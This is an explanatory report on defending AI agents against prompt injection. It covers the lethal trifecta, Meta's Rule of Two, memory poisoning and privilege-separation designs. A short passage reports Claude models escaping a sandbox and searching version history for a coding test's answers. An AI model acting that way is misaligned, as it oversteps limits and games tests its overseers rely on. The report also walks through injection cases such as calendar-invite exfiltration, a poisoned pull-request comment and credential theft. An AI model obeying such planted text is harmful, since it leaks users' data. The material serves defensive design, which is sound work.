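# Isolation, data-flow checks and limited tools for AI agents that handle secrets or act on outside systems

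## How an agent with secrets or outside access can be turned against its user

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call for actions such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. The user sets a task, and the model chooses the steps to complete it. People use agents to write and run code, search their mail, manage a calendar or browse the web. Much of this work requires giving the agent sensitive information or powers, such as private documents, access keys, or the ability to delete records and spend money.

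The same agent reads a lot of untrusted data, meaning content that an outsider could have written or altered. This includes web pages, incoming emails, shared files and the results of many tool calls. An outsider who expects an agent to read a page can put instructions on it. Text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. If the injection makes the agent move private data somewhere its owner did not allow, this is called exfiltration.

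The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers at Miggo Security found that an attacker could send someone a calendar invitation with instructions in its description, written in ordinary language. The instructions took effect only when the user asked Gemini, Google's assistant, a routine question such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the invitation, wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless-looking reply. The attacker could see the new event in many company calendars. The flaw was fixed after Miggo reported it.

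Attackers have begun to try similar attacks on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches for web pages that carry them, one by Google and one by the security firm Forcepoint. Google saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though this relative figure doesn't show how rare they are. Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, aimed at any agent able to make payments. Many of the others were pranks, and neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Researchers seem to have got further than criminals. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

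### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. A harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the model's tool calls and applies the rules. A user might, for example, ask Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

1. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request.
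2. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index the model's vocabulary. The model produces further tokens, and the software turns them back into text.
3. That text is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the model needs to see the README, so it requests a command that prints the file.
4. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.
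5. The model requests another tool call, perhaps an edit this time, and the cycle repeats until it returns a message to the user instead.

The model only emits text. The harness acts on that text, for example by opening a file or a network connection, so a developer can put a rule in the harness that applies no matter what the model emits.

The contents of the README are now part of the prompt. Bolin explains that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, and that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A sentence from the third tool result is therefore still in the model's input when the fortieth arrives, unless the harness has condensed the conversation in between.

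### Why injected instructions work

The harness labels the parts of the prompt. In the interface that Codex uses, every item has a role, and the roles rank from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant. Many agents add a role for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. But the labels and the contents reach the model as one sequence of tokens. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional programs have separate interfaces for separate kinds of input. An agent instead keeps the user's instructions and a stranger's web page in a single context.

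This attack resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and careless software pastes it into a command of its own. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never run the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate channels for commands and data, and predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, the model receives both instructions as part of the same text. David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate this vulnerability,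 and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote much the same in December 2025.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice, but not as a hard security boundary. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which label was present. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then labelled real user messages as tool output. Style outweighed the label, and across four models the probes still gave a probability of 76–88% that the messages were user text and never more than 20% that they were tool output. Simply stating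 that the following text came from the user also made the probes more likely to classify it as user text. The more strongly the probes classified an injected command as user text, the more often the attack worked. The four models are of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the result explains a mechanism but does not show how strongly it operates in the largest systems.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Its example is an email that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring but mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authority to look up employee records and submit them to an outside address. To catch such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

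The two accounts suggest different remedies. If models confuse one speaker with another, a model that kept the roles apart internally would resist even injections unlike those in its training. If the problem is persuasion, a model that knew exactly who wrote the email could still be swayed by a good story, as human staff can. The restructuring email fits both accounts because it combines a plausible story with a false claim of authority.

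### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on behalf of others long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

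A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. In Hardy's example, a compiler wrote debugging output to a file the user named, and staff had given it a permission that also let it write to the billing records. The compiler's code was correct until staff added that permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. To get debugging output, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing records.

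Gemini was such a deputy in the calendar case because it could read the victim's meetings and the attacker could not. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the classical fix requires a deputy that reliably keeps its authorities separate once it has the means to do so, and nobody can guarantee that a model will. He concludes that a designer should assume the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

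### Secrecy and integrity

A hijacked agent can violate secrecy, integrity or both. Secrecy, which security papers usually call confidentiality, means that private data reaches only those its owner allows. Integrity means that actions and records stay as the owner intended. Gemini violated both when it disclosed the meetings through an event the user had never requested. A consequential action is one that changes something outside the agent or discloses data, and so harms or could harm integrity or secrecy.

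Secrets and outside systems need separate protection. An agent that holds no secrets can still delete a folder, and one that can't change anything may still leak a password, for example by requesting a web address that contains it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Even if the software fixes the recipient and the sequence of steps in advance, an injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the body of the email, so the boss gets a false schedule from a trusted address.

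Researchers have mostly studied attacks on integrity, which corrupt what the system does. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 studied such attacks, four studied attacks that extract data and two studied attacks that stop the system working. Because these are counts of papers, they are a poor guide to what attackers want. The categories also overlap, because an attacker often hijacks an agent's actions to get its data.

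### Harm without an outside attacker

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, lists three sources of harm. The first is users who misuse agents, out of malice or carelessness, for example by telling an agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they do not understand. The second is models that take harmful actions no one requested. The third is outside attackers, who work through tools, files and networks, using both prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

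Anthropic's examples of misbehaviour come from its own Claude models, which have escaped a sandbox (an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach) to complete a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The engineers do not expect better models to end this misbehaviour. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, but they also find more ways around restrictions, including some that nobody thought to forbid.

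An attack can fit more than one of these categories. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. Its routine set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted the prompt in, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by its author, a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, so this was a prompt injection by that definition. But the text arrived with the user's full authority, so even a perfect ability to tell user text from tool output would have given the model no reason to refuse.

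### Chance of failure and blast radius

Anthropic splits an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The blast radius is the most damage the agent could do if it were fully hijacked or badly mistaken.

Training a model to ignore injections and filtering incoming text both lower the chance of failure, but neither limits what a hijacked agent can reach. Narrow permissions, sandboxes and spending caps limit the damage in the same way whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker. Human approval mainly lowers the chance that a harmful action goes through, provided the person notices it. Some measures reduce both the chance of failure and the damage. For example, an agent without web access encounters fewer injections and has one fewer channel through which stolen data can leave.

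Even if each attack on an agent is unlikely to work, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. A payment agent capped at $500 a day would then lose at most $500 on the day of the first success, while one with unrestricted use of the company account could lose the whole balance. According to Anthropic, safeguards and training have steadily reduced the chance of failure, but the potential damage has grown because companies keep granting agents more access.

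The harm a successful injection can do varies widely between agents. One hypothetical agent summarises files that a user selects, and cannot write files, send messages or make payments. Another reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. Both read untrusted data. An injection against the summariser produces a false summary, or perhaps a link that leaks private text when the user clicks it. The payment agent poses a harder problem because it must take the amount and account number from a document an outsider wrote, and a wrong payment may not be recoverable.

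### Where protection should lie

Most specialists would use several controls together. They disagree about which one has to hold when the others fail.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal private data through an agent that combines access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer any reliable guarantees.

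Anthropic would contain the agent's environment before trying to steer the model. Government agencies put more stress on permissions and the choice of task. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends strict privilege controls, human oversight and limiting agents to low-risk tasks. Its joint guidance with agencies from four other countries, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also recommends that organisations consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all.

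OpenAI relies more on the model itself. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse, and that a separate check on outgoing data catches the rest and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. Asking for confirmation relies on the user to judge the action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also relied on this at launch, requiring approval for every write, command and network request, but Anthropic found that users approved nearly everything.

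## The case for limiting which capabilities an agent holds at once

A developer can decide before a task starts which capabilities the agent will hold at the same time, whereas an approval prompt appears only after the agent has chosen its next step. The most damaging attacks need several capabilities together, so an agent that lacks one of them can't complete the attack, however convincing the prompt injection is.

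### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison named the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, uses an example to show what each one contributes. A developer asks a coding agent to review a stranger's pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and run its tests. According to a comment in one of the files, the test system first needs a diagnostics bundle, but the command given there would upload the developer's private SSH key, a file used to log in to other machines, to an outside address.

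To steal the key, the attacker needs the agent to read the comment, read the key and send the key out. Blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft, even if the model doesn't notice the trick. If the agent reviewed only code from trusted colleagues, it would never see the comment. If a sandbox hid the folder with the key, the agent could obey the comment but would find nothing to send. If the network blocked unapproved addresses, the agent could read the key but couldn't send it to the attacker.

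The task often determines which capability the agent must keep. An agent reviewing a stranger's code has to read it, so the developer has to either hide the key from the agent or cut off its network access. The developer has to do this in advance, because leaking a key, unlike deleting files, can't be undone by restoring a backup.

It is hard to block every way data can leave. Willison points out that a tool can send stolen data to an attacker by making a web request, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. A single tool can also supply all three parts of the trifecta. His example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models. The server could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private code repositories and create pull requests that exposed their contents.

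Willison lists fourteen earlier attacks of this kind on commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. But no vendor can block that route for a user who connects an email tool from one supplier to a browsing tool from another. *ASTELD* (2026) finds the full trifecta in OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own device. No security boundary separates the model that reads web pages and emails from the engine that runs its tools, and that engine has full system privileges.

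### Closing the exit in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional mode that removes one part of the trifecta. OpenAI offered it to enterprise customers in February and to personal accounts from June. In this mode ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An injection might still cause the model to request an address with a password in it, but the attacker's server would never receive the request. The mode also switches off several features, including file downloads and the agent mode that acts on websites.

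Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argued that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. He also liked that the limits are deterministic, with no AI model deciding when they apply. But he inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that even with the setting on, injections can still enter through a cached page or an uploaded file and produce a wrong answer, and data may still escape through apps that remain enabled. OpenAI advises company administrators to avoid write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the effect. In the Gemini attack, for example, the data leaked through a new calendar event, which looks like a change to the user's own records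 rather than a message to anyone.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta describes theft. An agent that deletes a database or pays a false invoice needs no channel for carrying data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, covers these cases as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta would allow an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

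- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent changes state when it takes a write action, such as editing a record or making a payment. Adding state changes to C extends the idea to cover integrity as well as secrecy. Meta also widened B to include sensitive systems, such as production settings, which an attacker may want to alter as well as read. If a task needs A, B and C without starting a new session with a fresh context, the agent must be supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

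Meta borrowed the name from *The Rule Of 2*, a coding guideline for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the guideline to 2019. It allows browser code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and an unsafe programming language (one that permits memory errors). Chromium's developers expect some bugs to survive and try to limit the damage each can do. Meta likewise expects some injections to succeed and tries to limit their damage.

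Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that summarises new mail, reads older mail for context and sends replies. A spam email tells it to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. With all of A, B and C, the bot can comply. Meta describes how each pair would stop the theft:

- In the BC configuration, the bot can read the private inbox and send mail, but it processes messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The spam never reaches the model.
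- In the AC configuration, the bot reads mail from anyone and can send freely, but it has no sensitive data, perhaps because it runs in a test environment. The injection may work, but the bot has nothing worth stealing.
- In the AB configuration, the bot reads everything, but it can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The injection may take over the bot without getting the data to the attacker.

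Only AB would give most people a useful mail assistant. A bot in a test environment can't manage a real inbox, and one that reads only close friends' messages would miss most of a working person's mail. In its other examples, Meta also chooses the pair that suits the job.

| Agent | Pair | Meta's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details | AB | A person confirms each booking or payment. The agent visits only addresses that trusted sources return, never ones it has constructed. |
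| Research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | AC | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. The agent gets little private information beyond the prompt. |
| Internal coder that works on production systems | BC | Software filters the agent's data by author. People review items that the filter wrongly blocked. |

The travel assistant still makes bookings. Meta treats C as under control once a person confirms the action and code limits the addresses, so in practice "no more than two" means that the agent can hold two properties freely and the third with restrictions. In a 2025 commentary, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, a security blogger welcomed this as an alternative to blocking the third property. This flexibility makes the rule practical for more products, but two agents with the same pair of letters may differ a lot in safety, depending on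 how well their developers built the restrictions.

### Switching configuration within a session

Many tasks need A, B and C, but not all at the same time. Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session, provided the change can't complete an attack that runs from A through B to C. In its example, an agent starts with A and C and browses the web. It then makes a one-way switch, gaining access to internal systems and losing the ability to communicate.

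*Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) describes such a design for an agent that fixes software bugs. In a research phase, the agent can search the web freely but can't see production data, the live data of the company's product. It loses web access before it can query that data. An injection from the research phase stays in the context and may steer what the agent does next, but the agent can't leak the data through web searches.

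The switch has to be one-way because removing a tool doesn't remove the text already in the prompt. If the agent regained web access after reading production data, its context would hold both the injection and the data, and it would have a way to send the data out. Duffield therefore requires a person to review the context before the agent returns to research. He also warns that the original bug ticket may contain private data, which a person has to remove before the research phase begins. The agent typically delivers its work as a pull request, which could also leak data, as one did in the GitHub attack. Duffield's design therefore works only if outsiders can't read what the agent writes in the second phase.

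Starting a new session with a fresh context is safer because the prompt contains neither the stranger's text nor the private data. But a summary passed on from the old session may carry the injection. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, shows that passing on one word can be enough. One of its agents sorts bug reports that anyone can write. The agent calls a program that gives each page to a separate subagent, which has no project files or network access, and asks it whether the page reports a particular kind of fault. The program reduces the subagent's reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and returns only that word to the agent.

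A choice among three words carries at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6), provided the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing more. A hijacked subagent can still return the wrong word and cause the sorting agent to dismiss a real bug, but the sorting agent never receives the attacker's instructions. This limit is too tight for tasks that need a paragraph from the page.

### Untrusted input and the power to act

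Two days after Meta published the rule, Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called it the best practical advice available while defences against injection remain unreliable. He particularly welcomed the addition of state changes, which his trifecta had left out. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private.

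Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also relabeled the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk". OpenAI's Atlas browser has a similar mode, in which the agent acts on the web without the user's credentials. Willison thought this "logged out mode" was very smart.

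Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes developers' job harder because they have to know which systems matter. The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, missed one when they added an AI agent in December 2025 to sort issues filed on GitHub. Khan reports in *Clinejection* that until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have hijacked this agent to compromise Cline's official releases. Willison (2026) explains that the sorting and nightly release workflows shared a cache of software packages. A hijacked agent could alter the cache, and when the release workflow loaded it, the attacker could steal the keys for publishing new versions.

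Someone exploited the flaw to publish a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads over eight hours.

The publishing keys belonged to the release workflow, and the sorting agent never needed them. The agent still had property B by Ayzenberg's definition, because it could write to a cache that the releases depended on. A developer could have found this only by tracing what other programs did with the files the agent could change.

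### Deciding whose text to trust

The BC configuration depends on separating trustworthy text from the rest. An attacker who takes over a friend's email account writes from a trusted address, and an honest friend may forward a stranger's message. A filter that trusted the user would also have let through the prompt that the employee pasted during Anthropic's internal exercise.

The blogger also points out that spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox, so a developer can't give the agent one without the other unless software can tell them apart. The blogger doubts that Meta's internal coder could filter code by author, since most code changes carry no cryptographic signature to prove who made them. Duffield adds that production data can itself contain untrusted content, such as a name or comment that a customer typed into a form. A coding agent with access to production data may therefore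 have A even if its filter on code works perfectly.

### Memory between sessions

Meta counts properties within one session, but many agents save notes in one session and load them in another. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, writes the loading step as

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's request in session t, M_{t−1} is the memory left by the previous session, and ρ is the mechanism that retrieves the relevant notes, c_t. The attacker alters a tool result in an earlier session, and the agent may then save the poisoned text itself, so the attacker doesn't need to interfere with session t.

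Two sessions can each satisfy the Rule of Two and still complete an attack together. Suppose that on Monday an agent reads a web page and the user's files (AB) but can't send or change anything outside, and it saves a note. On Tuesday it can send email and works only with the user's own files (BC), except that it also loads Monday's note. If the note contains an injection, Tuesday's agent has the attacker's instructions, the private data and a way to send it out.

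Researchers have shown that agents save such text. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content caused assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented memories about the user, which could influence how the assistants behaved later. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that shortening, summarising and ranking an agent's memories do not reliably remove malicious instructions. Lockdown Mode does not change how ChatGPT's memory works, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat. A memory planted by an injection while the mode is on could therefore take effect in a chat where it is off.

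The blogger asked whether C includes the agent's own saved state, and thought this would be crucial for agents with persistent notes. If C does include saved state, an agent that has read both untrusted text and private data can't save a note without supervision. Alternatively, the developer could let the agent save the note and count any session that loads it as having A. That requires recording where each memory came from, as *Zombie Agents* recommends.

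### Enforcement and supervision

Ordinary code can enforce limits on combinations of permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that checks the permissions proposed for a task. Under its example policy, an agent that can read the company database can't also send external email or make web requests. If the proposed permissions combine database access with either of these, the filter removes the permission to communicate.

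*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) matches each property to a control in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Rules on tools limit which content the agent reads, access roles and where secrets are placed limit the sensitive material it can reach, and network rules limit where it can send data.

If a task needs A, B and C together, someone or something has to supervise the agent. An agent with only A and B often relies on a person too, to approve the draft email or the booking, so its protection depends on that person's attention. Meta concedes that users may blindly confirm a warning, and that human approval doesn't suit some agents, such as those that run in the background. It hopes that other AI agents can eventually supervise instead, but if those agents also read text an attacker may have written, the safeguard would again depend on a model resisting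 injections.

Meta says the Rule of Two also does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer. Meta therefore presents it as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving a component only the permissions its task needs. For agents that operate Meta's infrastructure, Meta (2026) describes finer rules based on who is acting, what the action is and which asset it affects. These rules can let an agent delete a table of synthetic test data but not a table of employee records. Under the Rule of Two alone, an agent that reads nothing untrusted could delete either.

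## The case for keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

To follow the Rule of Two, a developer takes away one of the agent's three capabilities or has a person supervise it. A payment agent needs all three, because it has to read strangers' invoices, use the company's account and send money. Another approach is to split the agent so that the part that reads a stranger's text never decides what to do next.

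This approach is based on a principle from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that untrusted input must never trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, an agent that has read such input must have no tool that can violate secrecy or integrity. Its output must also be harmless to whoever uses it next, so it can't include a link that carries private data, or include text that would steer the agent later.

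Developers can apply this principle without knowing how well a model resists injections. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect better training and better detectors to remain fallible, and note that images that fool computer vision systems are still an unsolved problem after more than a decade of research. But a system with a vulnerable model can stay secure if ordinary code limits what the model's output can do.

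A developer has to know what an agent is for before writing those limits. The developer of an invoice assistant can list the tools it needs, mark which inputs come from outsiders and decide which actions those inputs may affect. A general-purpose agent should be able to use any tool on any input, so a rule that blocks an attack will often block a legitimate task too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore doubt that developers can secure general-purpose agents, but argue that they can already secure application-specific ones. They support this with designs for ten applications, which they analysed but did not test experimentally.

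### Choosing from a fixed menu

In the action-selector pattern, a model translates a request into one of several predefined tool calls, and the harness never shows the model the result. For example, a shop's chatbot could fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the page for changing a password or payment method. An injection in a web page or a database record can't affect the model, because the model never reads either.

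The customer's request, including any text pasted into it, still determines the action, so every action on the menu must be safe even if an attacker chooses it. The pattern also rules out much of what people want from a language model. If a user asks the model to move all tax-related PDFs into one folder, it can't open the files to see which ones concern tax, so the developer has to program that search in advance.

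### Fixing the plan in advance

Plan-then-execute lets the agent read the results of its tool calls. Before the model reads any untrusted data, it lists the calls it will make, and the harness blocks any call that isn't on the list. For an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss, the plan needs one call to read the calendar and another to write an email to the boss's address, with the body left blank.

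An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can alter the message body, because the model fills that in after reading the calendar. The boss might receive what looks like a request from the user to approve a payment.

*PlanGuard* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hijacking. In one, the agent calls a tool that the request never implied, such as sending an email when the user only wanted a summary. In the other, it calls the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as deleting a system folder when the user asked it to delete a temporary one. A fixed plan prevents unplanned calls, but it prevents wrong arguments only where it specifies the correct ones.

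A plan also gives little protection if its steps are too broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to two ordinary commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A fixed recipient doesn't help either when the user is replying to the attacker. Hidden text in the attacker's email could make the assistant look up more private information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

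Some tasks can't be planned in advance at all. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a definition that separates them from the rest. Let D be the set of possible states of the user's data. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

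A task is data independent if at least one sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the same two calls work for any inbox if the harness passes the emails along without the model reading them. Creating a calendar event only if the emails contain a meeting request is data dependent.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant will rarely need to let untrusted text determine its sequence of steps. But its plans must be flexible. If a user wants to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to work out who they are, perhaps by counting recent meetings. An outsider who sent enough invitations might then be counted as a collaborator.

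*ActGuard* (2026) assumes that an agent can rarely predict its whole sequence of actions, because later actions depend on results it hasn't seen. At each step, the agent predicts only which tools it might use next, and an audit compares its next choice with that prediction. The prediction doesn't limit which tools the agent can call. The agent also makes the prediction after reading earlier results, so an injection in those results could influence both the prediction and the choice. Predicting one step at a time makes the agent more adaptable, but it loses the guarantee that a fixed plan provides.

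### Reading each document separately

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the files with this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, it may follow instructions in a single malicious file to open others and send them to an attacker. In the map-reduce pattern, the harness starts a separate model for each file. This model has no harmful tools and returns only true or false for whether the file contains an invoice. Another model, or ordinary code, then collects the files marked true and sends the email.

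At worst, a malicious file is wrongly marked as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker able to plant the file could get the same result by planting a real invoice. But the model that writes the email has tools, so it must not read the matching files, which may contain an injection. Filenames may contain one too. The harness can avoid both problems by giving that model only file numbers and attaching the files itself.

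Reading documents separately also keeps instructions hidden in one from affecting the results for the others. A job applicant might use hidden white text in a CV to tell the model to ignore candidates from a certain company. If a separate model scores each CV, the hidden text can raise the applicant's own score but can't lower anyone else's. Separate reading works less well for questions that require reading several documents together, such as whether an invoice agrees with a contract.

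### A privileged model and a quarantined model

Map-reduce is a special case of a design that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two years earlier. It uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted data. The quarantined model reads that data and has no tools. The harness passes data between them and gives the privileged model only symbolic names for it. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works as follows:

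1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The harness fetches it, stores the text under the name VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1.
3. The harness replaces the name with the text of the email and sends it to the quarantined model, which writes the summary.
4. The harness stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model that it is ready.
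5. The privileged model asks the harness to display VAR2, and the harness shows the user the summary.

The privileged model handles the email without reading any of it. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the only model that reads it cannot delete anything.

The injection can still control what VAR2 contains. For example, Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Willison warns that a summary could also persuade the user to copy encoded text containing their private data into a website that promises a funny picture. He would therefore let an assistant show links and images only from approved addresses, though this can't stop a user from copying text by hand.

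An attacker may also control a variable that the privileged model uses as an argument. Suppose the quarantined model finds an email address in a document and stores it as VAR1, and the privileged model then sends a file to VAR1. The attacker can choose who gets the file, even though the privileged model followed the user's plan exactly. The code-then-execute pattern, in which the model writes a program for the task, can prevent this when combined with checks on where each value came from. Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines the two, and Willison welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in his design.

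Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He worried most about its complexity, because a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. He also expected it to make assistants less pleasant to use.

Other developers have loosened the separation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an architecture in which the planner reads untrusted documents and proposes actions, and a separate worker carries out those that a gate has authorised. An injection can therefore influence the proposals, so the gate has to refuse the harmful ones. The worker can also receive summaries of the documents, which Willison's rule would forbid because a summary may repeat the injection.

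Chrome's agent departs further from the original dual-model pattern. Its planning model reads web pages to decide what to do next, so untrusted text reaches the model that chooses actions. Google calls this model inherently vulnerable to injections. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the planner's output and has to catch bad choices after the planner makes them. Google says the dual-model pattern partly inspired the critic.

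### Removing the request from the prompt

All these designs can fail if the user's request contains the injection, whether the user is malicious or has pasted text from elsewhere. Context minimisation reduces this risk by deleting the request once the agent has used it. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model translates the request into a database query for current offers. The harness then removes the customer's message from the prompt, so the model writes its reply without seeing the instruction.

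The message can still influence the query. In Anthropic's internal exercise, the employee pasted a prompt with a step telling Claude to steal the credentials, so deleting the prompt afterwards would have been too late.

The agent may also copy the injection into its own notes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a doctor and puts the doctor's diagnosis into plain language. If the harness deletes the patient's message but keeps the summary, an injection can survive there. If it deletes both, the chatbot can't relate the diagnosis to what the patient said. The researchers suggest forcing the summary into a structure with no open-ended text.

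### Restricting the format of an answer

Willison's original proposal allowed the privileged model to read the quarantined model's output if software could verify it, for instance by checking that it was one of a fixed set of categories. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops this exception into a general method. The privileged model may read integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and enumerations, which are lists of permitted text values that the developer has written in advance. The quarantined model can return several such values together, but any free text must stay in a variable whose contents the privileged model can't read.

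A schema sets these rules for a whole answer by naming each field and specifying its type, and it may also set a numeric range or a maximum length. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to use enumerations and fixed schemas between the steps of a workflow, so that an attacker has no free-form channel for instructions or data.

Asking a model to follow a schema often fails, according to the security company Snyk. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model generates its answer. At each step, software excludes every token that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest. If a field must be true or false, the model can write only one of those two words, so an injected instruction cannot make it write anything else in that field.

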